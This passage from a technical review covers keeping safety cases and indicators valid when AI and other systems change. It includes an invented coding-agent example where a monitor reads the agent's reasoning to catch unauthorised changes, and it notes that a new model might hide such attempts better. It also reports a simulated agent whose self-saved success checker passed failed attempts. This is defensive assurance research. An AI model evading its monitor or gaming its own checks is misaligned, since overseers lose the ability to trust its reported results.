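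This comparison would not show which data to start collecting again, because neither mapping refers to the configuration that produced the data. An argument and its indicators could match perfectly even if every number came from a model that the company had switched off. F also extracts only what engineers can quantify. If the argument states that "an engineer reads each change" without a measure of how often that happens, the comparison could show nothing missing.

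Denney and Pai exclude changes to the safety architecture, their model of how causes, barriers and accidents connect, and give replacing a barrier as an example. The definition would therefore not yet cover a company swapping the monitor that watches its AI agent or putting a new filter in front of a model, since those changes replace or add a barrier. The definition is also still an outline. The features that Denney and Pai list for AdvoCATE include importing data, computing indicators and tracing them to claims, but not the two mappings.

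### Letting the data change the argument

Measurements can also prompt changes to the argument. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes connecting monitors on a running system to rules for updating its safety argument. When a monitor detects a change in something the argument relies on, a rule determines the response. Software can make some of the updates, and the rest are assigned to an engineer. The paper illustrates the idea with an aviation example and identifies what a formal version would need, but does not provide one.

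The later slides by Denney and colleagues give an example of a condition in such a system. A piece of evidence counts only while a monitored signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The status of the evidence then passes up the argument as a colour, by rules similar to those for tracing a change. The slides contrast this with the traditional view of a safety case, in which an argument that needs updating after the system enters service must have been invalid from the start.

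Ratiu and colleagues object that the early work on dynamic safety cases does not explain how to define the monitors, collect their data, link a violation to the argument or respond. Progress since then seems to have been slow. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work alongside people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) still describe practical applications as scarce.

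Dynamic safety cases are probably better suited to changes in the world than to new releases. If the weather gets worse, the monitors on an aircraft still work and can detect it. A new scaffold might write its logs in a different place. The monitor would then record no violations, and a rule that waits for a violation would never apply. The condition about three time steps is sensible here because it treats a missing signal as a failure.

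### A constructed example: a coding agent with a new model and scaffold

In an example with invented figures, a company's coding agent completes 2,000 tasks a day. The top claim is that the agent makes at most 1 unauthorised change in 100,000 tasks. Two smaller claims support it: the agent attempts an unauthorised change in at most 1 task in 1,000, and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning misses at most 1 attempt in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000.

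The argument also assumes that the agent's reasoning is legible, tasks take under an hour, and each task starts from an approved sandbox image (a standard copy of the isolated environment where the agent works). Each of these five supporting elements has an indicator with up-to-date data.

The company then installs a new model and, on the same day, a new scaffold that gives the agent a memory and lets tasks run for up to 8 hours. The memory requires a sixth element, the assumption that permission granted for one task does not carry over to the next. If a user once allowed the agent to edit the deployment settings, the agent might find that permission in its memory a week later and treat it as permanent.

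| Element | Indicator before the change | Outcome | Valid data now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim: at most 1 attempt in 1,000 tasks | Attempts found by the monitor or a later review, at most 1 per 1,000 tasks | Restart the data | No |
| Claim: the monitor misses at most 1 attempt in 100 | Attempts planted by staff that the monitor misses, at most 1 per 100 | Restart the data | No |
| Assumption: reasoning is legible | Sampled transcripts that reviewers cannot follow, at most 5 per 1,000 | Restart the data | No |
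| Assumption: tasks take under 1 hour | Tasks that run past 1 hour, at most 1 per 1,000 | Redefine for 8 hours | No |
| Assumption: tasks start from an approved sandbox image | Tasks that start from any other image, none allowed | Keep | Yes |
| New assumption: permissions do not carry over | None | Add | No |

The attempt rate depends on the model, so the old model's count shows little about the new model's rate. The claim is also harder to meet than it was, because the threshold applies per task and tasks can now run longer. When tasks ran to the old one-hour limit, the agent was allowed one attempt per 1,000 hours of work. If it continues at that hourly rate in 8-hour tasks, it will make 8 attempts per 1,000 tasks and breach the threshold.

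The company measures the monitor with planted attempts because real ones are rare. At the permitted rate, it would take 100,000 tasks to see 100 real attempts. But the old planted attempts imitated the old model, and the monitor now has to follow a different model's reasoning, which can run for up to 8 hours. The reviewers' judgements about legibility were also based on the old model.

The limit on task length needs a new definition because the company has deliberately made the old assumption false. The company can't tell from its old records how many tasks will exceed 8 hours, because the previous scaffold stopped tasks after one hour. The sandbox indicator is still valid because a separate program launches the sandbox and checks the image before the agent starts, and the company changed neither that program nor the image.

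Only one of the six elements has valid data, but an audit that only checks for links would find an indicator on five of them, or 83%. The count for the company's lagging indicator on the top claim also has to restart.

### Indicators that watch the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs, indicators of whether a set of SPIs is working. Three of them could reveal the problem at the coding company. Meta-SPI 1 detects system-level losses that occur without a breach of any lower-level SPI. Meta-SPI 2 detects breaches of an SPI on a higher-level claim that occur without a breach of any lower-level SPI. Meta-SPI 7 detects higher-level breaches that are still unexpected after developers have updated their lower-level SPIs.

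All three work only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the new agent makes unauthorised changes in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, which is ten times the permitted rate. At 2,000 tasks a day, the second unauthorised change would happen after about ten days on average and breach the top indicator. Meta-SPI 2 could then record that no lower-level indicator had given warning. If the rate were only twice the permitted one, this would take about 50 days. Meta-SPI 7 would take longer still, because the company would first have to update its lower-level indicators and then suffer another surprise.

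Meta-SPIs can still be useful despite the delay, because they can expose an assumption that nobody thought to write down, which inspecting the written argument might never reveal. However, Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated their meta-SPIs. When a release creates a gap, the company can do a simpler check on the first day by counting how many elements have data from the current configuration. In this example, one in six would have such data before the new agent had completed any tasks.

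### Tightening the top claim tenfold

Suppose the company now decides that it can tolerate only 1 unauthorised change in 1,000,000 tasks. The product of the attempt rate and the miss rate then has to fall by a factor of ten. The company can require at most 1 attempt in 10,000 tasks and keep the monitor's threshold unchanged. It can keep the attempt threshold unchanged and require the monitor to miss at most 1 attempt in 1,000. Or it can tighten both thresholds, to about 1 attempt in 3,200 tasks and 1 miss in 320 attempts.

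The argument doesn't determine which of these is best. In their slides, Denney and colleagues suggest keeping the targets of barriers that perform well and reallocating the rest of the safety target among the others. The amount of testing required also matters. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses at most 1 attempt in 1,000, staff would need to plant about 3,000 attempts and have the monitor catch all of them, compared with about 300 for the old threshold. To be equally confident that the agent makes at most 1 attempt in 10,000 tasks, the company needs about 30,000 tasks without an attempt. The agent completes that many in 15 days of ordinary work, but they count as evidence only if the later review finds the attempts that the monitor misses.

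The choice of which claim to tighten also affects the assumptions. The company tolerates 5 illegible transcripts per 1,000. If the monitor misses every attempt it can't read, and attempts are as likely to be illegible as other work, illegibility alone causes a miss rate of 5 in 1,000. That is half of what the old claim about the monitor allowed, but five times what a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows. Tightening the monitor's claim therefore requires a legibility threshold well below 1 in 1,000. If the company tightens the claim about attempts instead, it can keep the legibility threshold, but the agent can make at most one attempt per 80,000 hours when its tasks last the full 8 hours, compared with one per 1,000 hours at the start of this example.

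Even the sandbox indicator may provide too little evidence for the new top claim, although its data are still valid and its threshold is already zero and cannot be tightened. If the company has recorded 400,000 starts without a wrong image, it can be 95% confident only that wrong images occur in fewer than about 1 in 130,000 tasks. That was adequate for the old top claim, but if one wrong image could be enough to cause an unauthorised change, the record is far too short for the new one. The company would need about 3 million starts, which would take roughly four years. It would do better to verify the code that blocks unapproved images, use that verification as evidence, and keep the indicator as a check on the code.

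The lagging indicator on the top claim now needs an exposure of 1,000,000 tasks instead of 100,000, which means 500 days of operation instead of 50. If the company replaces the model again before then, it will have to either restart the count from zero or justify carrying some of it over.

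## How far earlier field data counts for a new version

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, makes it very hard to justify carrying an indicator's old data over to a new version. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the standard accepts a record of past operation only from an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider this too strict, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. The old record is therefore still relevant, though less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors often avoid this problem by reusing all the old evidence or discarding all of it.

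### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

If testing starts again for a new version, the number of tasks needed depends on how rare the failure has to be. Suppose a system fails on each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is 5%, then n tasks without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than p. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n of about 3/p.

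| Failure rate to support | Tasks needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 tasks a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3 days |
| 6 in 100,000 | About 49,000 | 49 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 300 days |

If a company replaces its model after 49 days, the model's own record can therefore support a claim of about 6 failures in 100,000 tasks at best. These figures also assume no failures. After a single failure, a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 474,000 tasks instead of 300,000.

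The same arithmetic requires even more data for self-driving cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver.

### Updating an estimate after a change

Bayesian statistics is a way to combine old and new data. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what someone believes about an unknown rate before seeing the new data, and updates it with each observation. Denney and Pai use a beta distribution for their taxiing aircraft. Beta(*a*, *b*) works like a record of *a* successes and *b* failures, with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*).

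Flight tests of the handover to the backup produced 24 successes and 8 failures, which give a prior of Beta(24, 8) with a mean of 0.75. After the operator delayed the handover, there were 6 more successes and 4 more failures. Adding these gives Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714.

Adding the counts makes sense only if "failure" means the same thing in both records. This is a statistical reason for Denney and Pai's rule against redefining the metric. If two of the four failures had counted as successes under a looser definition, the result would have been Beta(32, 10), with a mean of 0.762, and the relaxed handover would have looked like an improvement.

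Denney and Pai then recalculate the chance of a runway departure, which rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. They divide the new estimate by the approved one to get a risk ratio of 1.49. The official risk category doesn't change, because the risk matrix they use has only five broad probability bands, so an auditor who looked only at the category would miss the 49% increase. Denney and Pai suggest following the trend in the ratio over time, which would also reveal a series of small increases.

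Most of this increase comes from a higher estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings. Denney and Pai raise that estimate from 5% to 6.7%, or by a third, because each failed handover implies that the markings had been obscured. The handover's estimated chance of failure rises by only a seventh.

The two updates seem inconsistent. The first counts all ten taxi operations as tests of the handover, but in the second, the markings are obscured in only four of them. If the aircraft needed the handover only those four times, the handover failed every time, and the estimate should be 24 successes out of 36, or 0.667. A safeguard's indicator should count as exposure only the occasions when the system needed the safeguard. For a monitor that watches an AI agent, those are the tasks in which the agent attempted something forbidden.

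### Choosing a weight for the old data

Denney and Pai give each flight test as much weight as each later operation. The later operations alone give an estimated success rate of 0.6, but including the 32 flight tests raises the estimate to 0.714. An auditor who trusts the flight tests less can multiply their success and failure counts by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding the counts from later operations.

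| Weight of old data | Prior | After 6 successes and 4 failures | Mean | What would justify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Beta(24, 8) | Beta(30, 12) | 0.714 | The change could not have affected the handover, and the tests resembled real operation |
| Half | Beta(12, 4) | Beta(18, 8) | 0.692 | Records of similar changes show that old results predict new ones, but imperfectly |
| None | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(7, 5) | 0.583 | The change altered what the tests measured, or nobody knows its effect |

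Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Giving the earlier field data full weight is hard to defend when estimating how the relaxed handover performs, because the operator changed the timing of the handover. Half weight has no special justification either. A company could justify a particular weight only by checking, across its earlier updates, how well each version's failure rate predicted the next one's.

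Discarding old data can be less cautious than keeping it. If all ten new handovers had succeeded, the estimate would be 0.81 with full weight on the old data and 0.92 with none. A company could therefore make a new version look better by discarding a poor record, so auditors should set the weight before they see the new data.

Discounts also compound over repeated updates. Suppose the company with 1,000 tasks a day replaces its model every 49 days and counts only half of its accumulated record each time. Even if no version ever fails, its effective exposure never exceeds 98,000 tasks, which supports a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. To support 1 in 100,000, it would have to carry over about 84% of the record at every replacement.

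### Independent tasks and representative use

These calculations assume that tasks fail independently and at a constant rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) limits such constant-rate models to a vehicle that does not change and operates under statistically stable conditions. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about their own model, and add that past operation must sample the same mix of situations as future operation, so a summer record, for example, is a poor guide to winter operation.

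Outcomes are not independent when tasks resemble each other. If an agent's 49,000 tasks come in batches of 20 near-copies that always succeed or fail together, the company has only 2,450 independent observations. That is enough to support a failure rate of about 1 in 800 rather than 6 in 100,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers the extreme case of a system slightly worse than required whose runs all succeed or all fail. After one success, such a system would always succeed, so a long record without failures is not enough to tell it apart from a better one.

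Earlier field data can stop being representative even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1 of every million routine tasks and 100 of every million deployment tasks. If 5% of its work is deployment, the overall rate is about 6 per million. If users then give it more responsibility and deployment rises to 20%, the rate rises to about 21 per million. A better model makes this shift more likely, because people tend to give harder work to a system that has impressed them. The new version could therefore be safer than the old one on every type of task and still fail more often overall.

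### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

An assessor who chooses a single prior or weight may be claiming to know more than the evidence shows. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. It then finds the most pessimistic result given by any prior that fits those beliefs.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) use confidence in an old system to assess its replacement. The key input is the assessor's confidence that the new system is no more likely to fail than the old one. In one example, this confidence is 90%, and the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected failure rate is 11%, mostly because the remaining 10% allows for a system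 that always fails. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the rate falls to about 0.1%.

However, the worst case can't fall any further, no matter how many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has not said that the old system was any better than 1 in 1,000, or that the new one is better than the old. More detailed knowledge of the old system removes or lowers this limit. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being free of faults, 10,000 demands without a failure bring the worst case down to about 4 in 100,000.

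Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the assessor's beliefs about the old system unchanged as the prior for the new one, which is what full weight does in the taxiing example. They prove that this is too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 and c is 100%. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000, while reusing the old beliefs gives 0.9 in 100,000.

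The difference comes from how the possibility that the old system was unreliable carries over to the new one. With the shortcut, the new system might be very unreliable, but the tests soon rule that out. "No worse" also allows for a new system that improved just enough to pass the tests, which is much harder to rule out.

Salako and colleagues calculate how much new operation the old record can replace. In their example, a company wants 95% confidence that its car has at most 1 fatal accident per 100 million miles in a new city. It is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that in each city. If the company ignores the old city, it needs 75.5 million miles without a death in the new one. If it is 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous, their formula gives these results:

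| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles needed in the new city |
| --- | --- |
| 75.5 million | About 51 million |
| 460 million | About 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | About 87 million |

In the last row, a huge safe record makes the task harder, which looks absurd. This happens because the stated beliefs allow for the possibility that the new city is only just too dangerous if the old one was extremely safe. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this, and advise the assessor to look for further evidence that rules out that possibility. The old record also helps only if the confidence in "no worse" is high enough. If that confidence drops from 95% to 80%, below the company's confidence in the car itself, the old miles count for nothing in the formula.

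Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find a similarly modest benefit from earlier data for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse, supported by a fall in the share of difficult situations from 14% to 9%. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The car and its software stay the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

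Bishop and colleagues ask how likely a system is to get through its next period of operation without an accident. This more modest question may suit short-lived versions better. They start with the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If this is 92%, then after an accident-free period of any length, the operator can be 95% confident of no accidents over a further period five times as long. A version that runs for 49 days would need about 8 days without an accident to give the operator that confidence about the other 41. If the starting probability is only 50%, it would need about 41 days to give the same confidence about the last 8.

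A 92% chance of having no dangerous faults isn't credible for a language model. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes for obstacles. The closest equivalent for an AI agent might be the program that launches its sandbox. A single accident would also remove all the confidence their method had built up.

When a vehicle gets frequent upgrades, Bishop and colleagues suggest counting the old version's record as the new version's, provided there is a convincing case that the upgrade did not reduce safety. They expect any resulting error to be pessimistic. Littlewood and colleagues' warning about this shortcut suggests that the error may not be pessimistic once the new version has its own record to add.

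### Whether a retrained model is probably no worse

All of this depends on good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues list several possible grounds for believing this, three of which concern a changed system.

The case for counting earlier field data is strongest when the change is an added independent safeguard. If a company leaves its model alone and adds a filter that can only block actions, any dangerous action that gets through would also have got through before, so the failure rate should be no higher than it was. Some doubt remains because engineers might review the agent's work less carefully once they know about the filter.

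Another reason to count earlier field data is that developers repaired a known fault and changed nothing else. How much confidence this gives depends on how often similar repairs have made things worse. This reasoning applies poorly to retraining, which can change the whole network. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to machine learning systems may move the failure rate up and down without lasting improvement.

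The last ground is that the developers used a better process, as is probably usual for a new generation of a language model. Salako and colleagues point out that this is a belief about systems built that way in general, and any particular one may be an exception. The better process also has to reduce the specific failure that the indicator counts. For example, a model that writes better code could still be more likely to edit files without permission.

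Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor might set c at 50% for a bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Even if that were safe to assume for retraining, it would help little. Suppose the old system's failure rate has a Beta(1, 1000) distribution, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000. With c at 50%, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system stays above about 7 in 10,000, however many tests the system passes.

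A company could try to estimate c from its own history by recording, for each indicator, whether each retrained version was worse than the one before. Starting from a uniform prior, it would need 18 updates in a row with no deterioration to reach an estimate of 95%, which would take about two years and five months at one update every 49 days. This method wouldn't work for rare failures. If two versions each complete 49,000 tasks without a failure, the company knows only that both failure rates are probably below 6 in 100,000, and can't tell which is lower. It would have to compare more frequent events, such as blocked attempts, and assume that they still predict rare failures after retraining.

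Nobody seems to have tested the "no worse" premise on retrained language models in this way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more recent extensions of the method to evolving vehicles, including one that again assumes improvement. Without evidence for a high c, a company is better off restarting the count after retraining. In the last example, 49,000 tasks without a failure would by themselves support a failure rate of 6 in 100,000, less than a tenth of the floor from relying on the old system's record.

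## Tests of incremental re-audit methods on example systems and with engineers

Incremental methods are supposed to save engineers a full re-audit without missing any damage. In most published tests, researchers apply their own method to an example they chose. Such a demonstration can show that a method is feasible, but not how often it misses something. The best evidence on misses is a count of stale results in 714 machine learning projects, and the best on effort comes from surveys and interviews with engineers.

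### Safety contracts for an aircraft's brakes

In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate (2017) calculate in advance how much worse a part can get before the system needs a redesign. Their example is an aircraft's wheel-braking system with two control units, each with its own power supply. They use a fault tree to calculate the probability of the failure at its top, which must not exceed 33 in a million.

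Sensitivity analysis finds out how far an input can move before a result crosses a limit. Jaradat and Bate build it into a six-step process:

1. Share out the spare margin at the top of the tree among the events below, so that each event has a maximum allowed probability.
2. Write these limits into safety contracts. A safety contract is a guarantee that holds as long as a list of assumptions holds.
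3. Attach each contract to every claim in the safety argument about the same event.
4. When somebody proposes a change, enter the new probability and check which contracts still hold.
5. If the tree can absorb the change, share out the remaining margin again.
6. Update the contracts with the new limits.

One of their contracts covers an event in the first control unit that has two possible causes, a failed power supply and one other failure. The contract guarantees that the event's probability is at most 10.2 in 10,000, assuming that the logic of the tree stays the same and both causes stay within their limits. If both causes are allowed to become more likely, the limit for a power supply failure is 3.17 in 10,000. If only the power supply failure is allowed to become more likely, its limit is 8.68 in 10,000. Its current probability is 0.675 in 10,000, far below both limits.

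Jaradat and Bate then replace the power supplies in both units with three less reliable models:

| Failure probability of the new supply | Probability at the top of the tree (limit: 33 in a million) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 in 10,000 | 1.6 in a million | The contracts closest to the supplies absorb the change |
| 50 in 10,000 | 28.1 in a million | A contract higher up the tree absorbs it |
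| 60 in 10,000 | 39.4 in a million | No contract absorbs it, and the system needs major changes |

The first replacement is more than four times as likely to fail as the current supply, but it is within the limit of 3.17. The engineers have to replace the description of the old supply, but they don't have to change the design or the structure of the argument. The second replacement exceeds both limits in the sample contract, so the engineers have to look further up the tree for a contract that still holds. The third is a fifth more likely to fail than the second, but it raises the probability at the top by 40%. These figures fit a tree in which both units have to fail, so the probability at the top grows roughly with the square of the supply's failure probability. On that basis, the tree could tolerate a supply with a failure probability of up to about 55 in 10,000, roughly 80 times that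 of the current supply.

In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) also proposes using the limits in contracts as thresholds for data from operation, which would make them indicators. Even the first replacement would then affect indicators throughout the tree. The old limits are still safe as a set, but the new supply has a margin of only about 5%. Step 5 increases it by taking margin from other events. If an engineer raised the supply's threshold and forgot to lower the others, every indicator could be within its threshold while the system exceeded its limit.

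Jaradat describes the finding that contracts can help with maintenance as preliminary. The three replacements are calculations on one fault tree, so they don't show how much time engineers would save or how often they would apply a contract wrongly.

A language model rarely has a fault tree like this. A manufacturer can test many identical power supplies and publish a failure probability, but a neural network has no separate parts whose failure rates developers could measure this way. Its failure rate also depends on what users ask, and some users may be trying to make it fail. Two copies of the same model would tend to fail on the same requests, so developers couldn't multiply their failure probabilities to estimate how often both fail. Retraining might also introduce a new way to fail, which would break the contract's assumption that the tree's logic stays the same.

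Engineers could still draw a small tree around the model. In the earlier example of a coding agent, the company allowed one unauthorised attempt per 1,000 tasks and one missed attempt per 100 attempts, so that unauthorised changes would occur in at most 1 task in 100,000. If tests show that the monitor misses only 1 attempt in 400, a contract could allow the attempt rate to rise to 1 in 250 tasks. But a new model that makes more attempts might also hide them better, and then both rates would rise. The company would have to test the monitor on the new model before relying on the higher limit.

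### Tagged arguments

Engineers can also search a tagged safety argument for the effects of a change. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype for an automated factory vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to brake for obstacles. The vehicle's safety argument treats false alarms as harmless because nothing should hit the vehicle from behind if it stops for an obstacle that isn't there. They express this as a formula. In simplified form, it means that if whatever is following the vehicle stays at least its own maximum braking distance away, it cannot hit the vehicle during a false-alarm stop.

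Each term in the formula has tags, such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the factory bought heavier trucks that took longer to stop, an engineer could search for "braking distance", find the formula and check whether the trucks keep far enough back. The prototype displays invalid evidence in red. It can also help engineers confirm that a change is safe. For example, if the camera processes more frames per second, the vehicle stops in a shorter distance, so the change does not reduce safety.

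Cheng and colleagues divide changes into three levels of difficulty. If all the evidence is still valid, engineers only update the numbers stored in the argument. If some of it is invalid, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the network has to do a different kind of task, such as labelling every pixel instead of finding whole objects, it can make different kinds of error, and people have to rework the argument. Cheng and colleagues suggest that engineers might repeat some of the tests even at the easiest level, because the argument may have gaps.

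Their prototype shows that such a search is possible, but they report no measurements of the time it saves or the changes it misses. The search won't find assumptions that nobody has tagged. Translating an assumption into a formula can also weaken it. For example, "An engineer reads each change" could become a check that every merged change has a named approver, but a person can approve a change without reading it.

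### Retraining one part of an argument

*The missing link* gives a worked numerical example, although the researchers did not retrain anything. In the example, a detector uses laser scans to find other vehicles, and the danger is that the car hits a stopped vehicle ahead. The researchers calculate that this could happen only if the detector missed the vehicle in at least 14 frames, because the tracking software drops an object after 9 missed frames in a row and braking would then have to stop for about 5 more.

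On public road data, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11%. A formula converts each rate into the probability of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames it takes to stop. The average of the two probabilities, weighted by how common crowded scenes are, is about 1 in 10,000.

Engineers can use the same formula to calculate the effect of retraining. If retraining raised the miss rate in ordinary frames from 5.2% to 8%, they would enter one new test result and leave the rest of the argument alone. The calculated probability of a dangerous series of misses would rise to about 1 in 1,300, nearly eight times as high. An engineer who looked only at the miss rate could easily underestimate the increase in risk, so recalculating the claims that depend on that rate is useful as well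 as quick.

The result also depends on the amount of test data. Most of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, because 67 crowded frames leave a lot of uncertainty. With ten times as many crowded frames and the same miss rate, the total calculated risk would fall to about 1 in 86,000 without any change to the detector. A retrained detector could therefore look safer than the old one just because engineers tested it on more data.

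A more serious problem is that the formula treats misses in different frames as independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one in the first frame is likely to keep missing it. If retraining left the detector unable to detect a type of trailer that makes up 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles, the overall miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. But dangerous series of misses would occur at least once in every 1,000 approaches, ten times as often as the original calculation allowed. Retraining can therefore invalidate the formula as well as the numbers in it, so engineers should also recheck how the misses cluster.

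In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) address a different part of the argument, the claims that the data used to develop a component are sufficient. When the range of situations the component must handle changes, their method traces the effect on datasets and performance requirements and recommends a response to the engineer. They built it into an existing modelling tool and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector, so this is also evidence of feasibility on one example.

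### Proposals for AI systems

Lee and colleagues describe a template, the continuous-evolution pattern, for arguing that a system is still safe after model updates, retraining, new data, scaffold changes or new tools. They have not tried it. Their case study uses another of their patterns, which compares a new system with an existing process when nobody knows the right answers.

In the case study, GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time when one was GPT-4o and 3.0% when both were human, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse. If those percentages count bids, the difference is less than one bid. They did not update the AI system during the study, so the results provide little evidence about whether the continuous-evolution pattern would detect a bad update.

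Comparing each version only with the one before also allows gradual decline. If each update makes failures 10% more frequent and the tests are too small to detect the increase, failures will be about 2.6 times as frequent after ten updates, even though every version passed its comparison. Lee and colleagues allow comparison with the previous version or with an alternative system. A developer could reduce this problem by also comparing every new version with one fixed baseline.

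Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, propose stricter records for robots that revise their own software. Each generation's record would list the checks run on each component version, and a rule would mark the dependent checks as stale when a version changed. For each candidate change, the record would also state which safeguard depends on it, what has been rechecked and which hazards remain. Luo and colleagues say they inferred these requirements from failures in the studies they reviewed, and that testing them over several generations is still an open problem.

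They consider a single timestamp or confidence score inadequate because it does not show which assumption is out of date. For example, a new gripper may invalidate a robot's limit on force but not its general strategy for recovering a dropped object. Engineers could then reuse the strategy, adapt it to the new gripper, test it again or retire it.

Luo and colleagues report experiments on related ideas. In one simulated study, an agent saved a program to check whether its attempts had succeeded. Of the 699 later attempts that the program marked as successful, 91% had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, although an indicator that relied on the program would have shown excellent results. Two similar runs without the faulty program ended with success rates of 15.5% and 23.6%.

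Another simulation study compared two ways of adopting changes to a robot agent's scaffold. When the robot adopted every revision, its performance deteriorated within a few rounds. When it adopted only revisions that outperformed the current version, its success rate on new tasks rose from 51% to 67%. This supports testing a change before adopting it, but the study measured task success, not safety. Luo and colleagues warn that an overall improvement can hide new failures in cases that the old version handled correctly, so they recommend also checking each task separately.

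Two other papers from 2026 give formal rules for marking stale evidence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) represents inputs, intermediate results and evidence as a graph. After a change, everything downstream of the change is invalid unless the engineers have a rule that names the claim they want to keep and explains why it still holds. The paper proves that evidence with no path from the change remains valid if the graph contains every relevant dependency and every change gets a new version. It describes this result as a direct consequence of a complete graph, and identifies completeness as the hard part.

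*Assay* (2026) applies a similar rule to claims about software. It gives each module a hash, a short code calculated from the module's contents and everything it imports. Editing a shared module changes its hash and the hash of every module that depends on it, which makes the claims about those modules stale. An AI coding agent can run the same calculation before an edit to see how much evidence the edit would invalidate.

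A hash of a language model's weights would detect retraining but, like the tracing rules, could not narrow down which claims about the model's behaviour the retraining affected. A company that rents its model may not have access to the weights, in which case it could hash only its own prompts, tools and settings.

### A count of stale results in 714 projects

The soundness proofs for tracing methods also assume a complete list of dependencies. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) measured how often these lists are incomplete in public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing machine learning pipelines. A pipeline is a series of stages, such as cleaning data, training a model and evaluating it. Developers list the inputs of each stage, and DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or one of the listed inputs has changed.

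Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) from 714 projects. For each commit, they compared the stages that DVC's rule would rerun with the stages whose code or settings had changed according to their own analysis of the code. They also tried several alternative rules:

| Rule for deciding what to rerun | Stage runs needed | Commits that reuse a stale result |
| --- | --- | --- |
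| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% |
| Trust the developers' lists | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| Add all imported code to the lists automatically | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Add imported code, and rerun all Python stages when the software environment changes | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| Trust the lists, but rerun everything if a relevant file that is on no list changes | 54.7% | 0.4% |

The last column counts only changes to code and settings. If changes to the software environment, such as a new library version, also count, the developers' lists lead to stale results in 13.2% of commits. The rule in the third row still does so in 10.5%, while the last two rules stay at 0.4%.

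About 31% of projects had at least one stale result. Incomplete lists were much more common. In the latest versions, 54% of the Python stages left some code they used off their lists. Most omissions usually do no harm because the omitted file rarely changes on its own, which may explain why developers don't notice them.

Many of the stale results would probably have been the same after a rerun. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 cases by hand and found a real missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes could plausibly have affected the result. From this, they estimate that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that was plausibly wrong. In one of the 14, which is close to a scaffold change, developers had rewritten the system prompt of the language model agents they were benchmarking. The prompt was not on the list of inputs, so DVC would have kept the old benchmark results.

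Evaluation results were the most likely to be stale. Of those that DVC's rule reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. This is a problem for safety arguments, which cite evaluation results as evidence.

One case comes from the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the pipeline it uses to value homes for tax. In January 2024, a developer corrected a line in the script that evaluates whether the valuations are fair. The line was meant to keep estimated values from falling below 1 but instead kept them from rising above 1. The script was not on the list of inputs, so the standard DVC command would have kept the old evaluation. In the 264 commits before the office corrected its lists in August 2024, the replay found stale results in 83, including 50 stale evaluations. It found none in the next 141 commits. The replay shows what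 DVC's rule would have done, but it doesn't show whether the office relied on an outdated evaluation.

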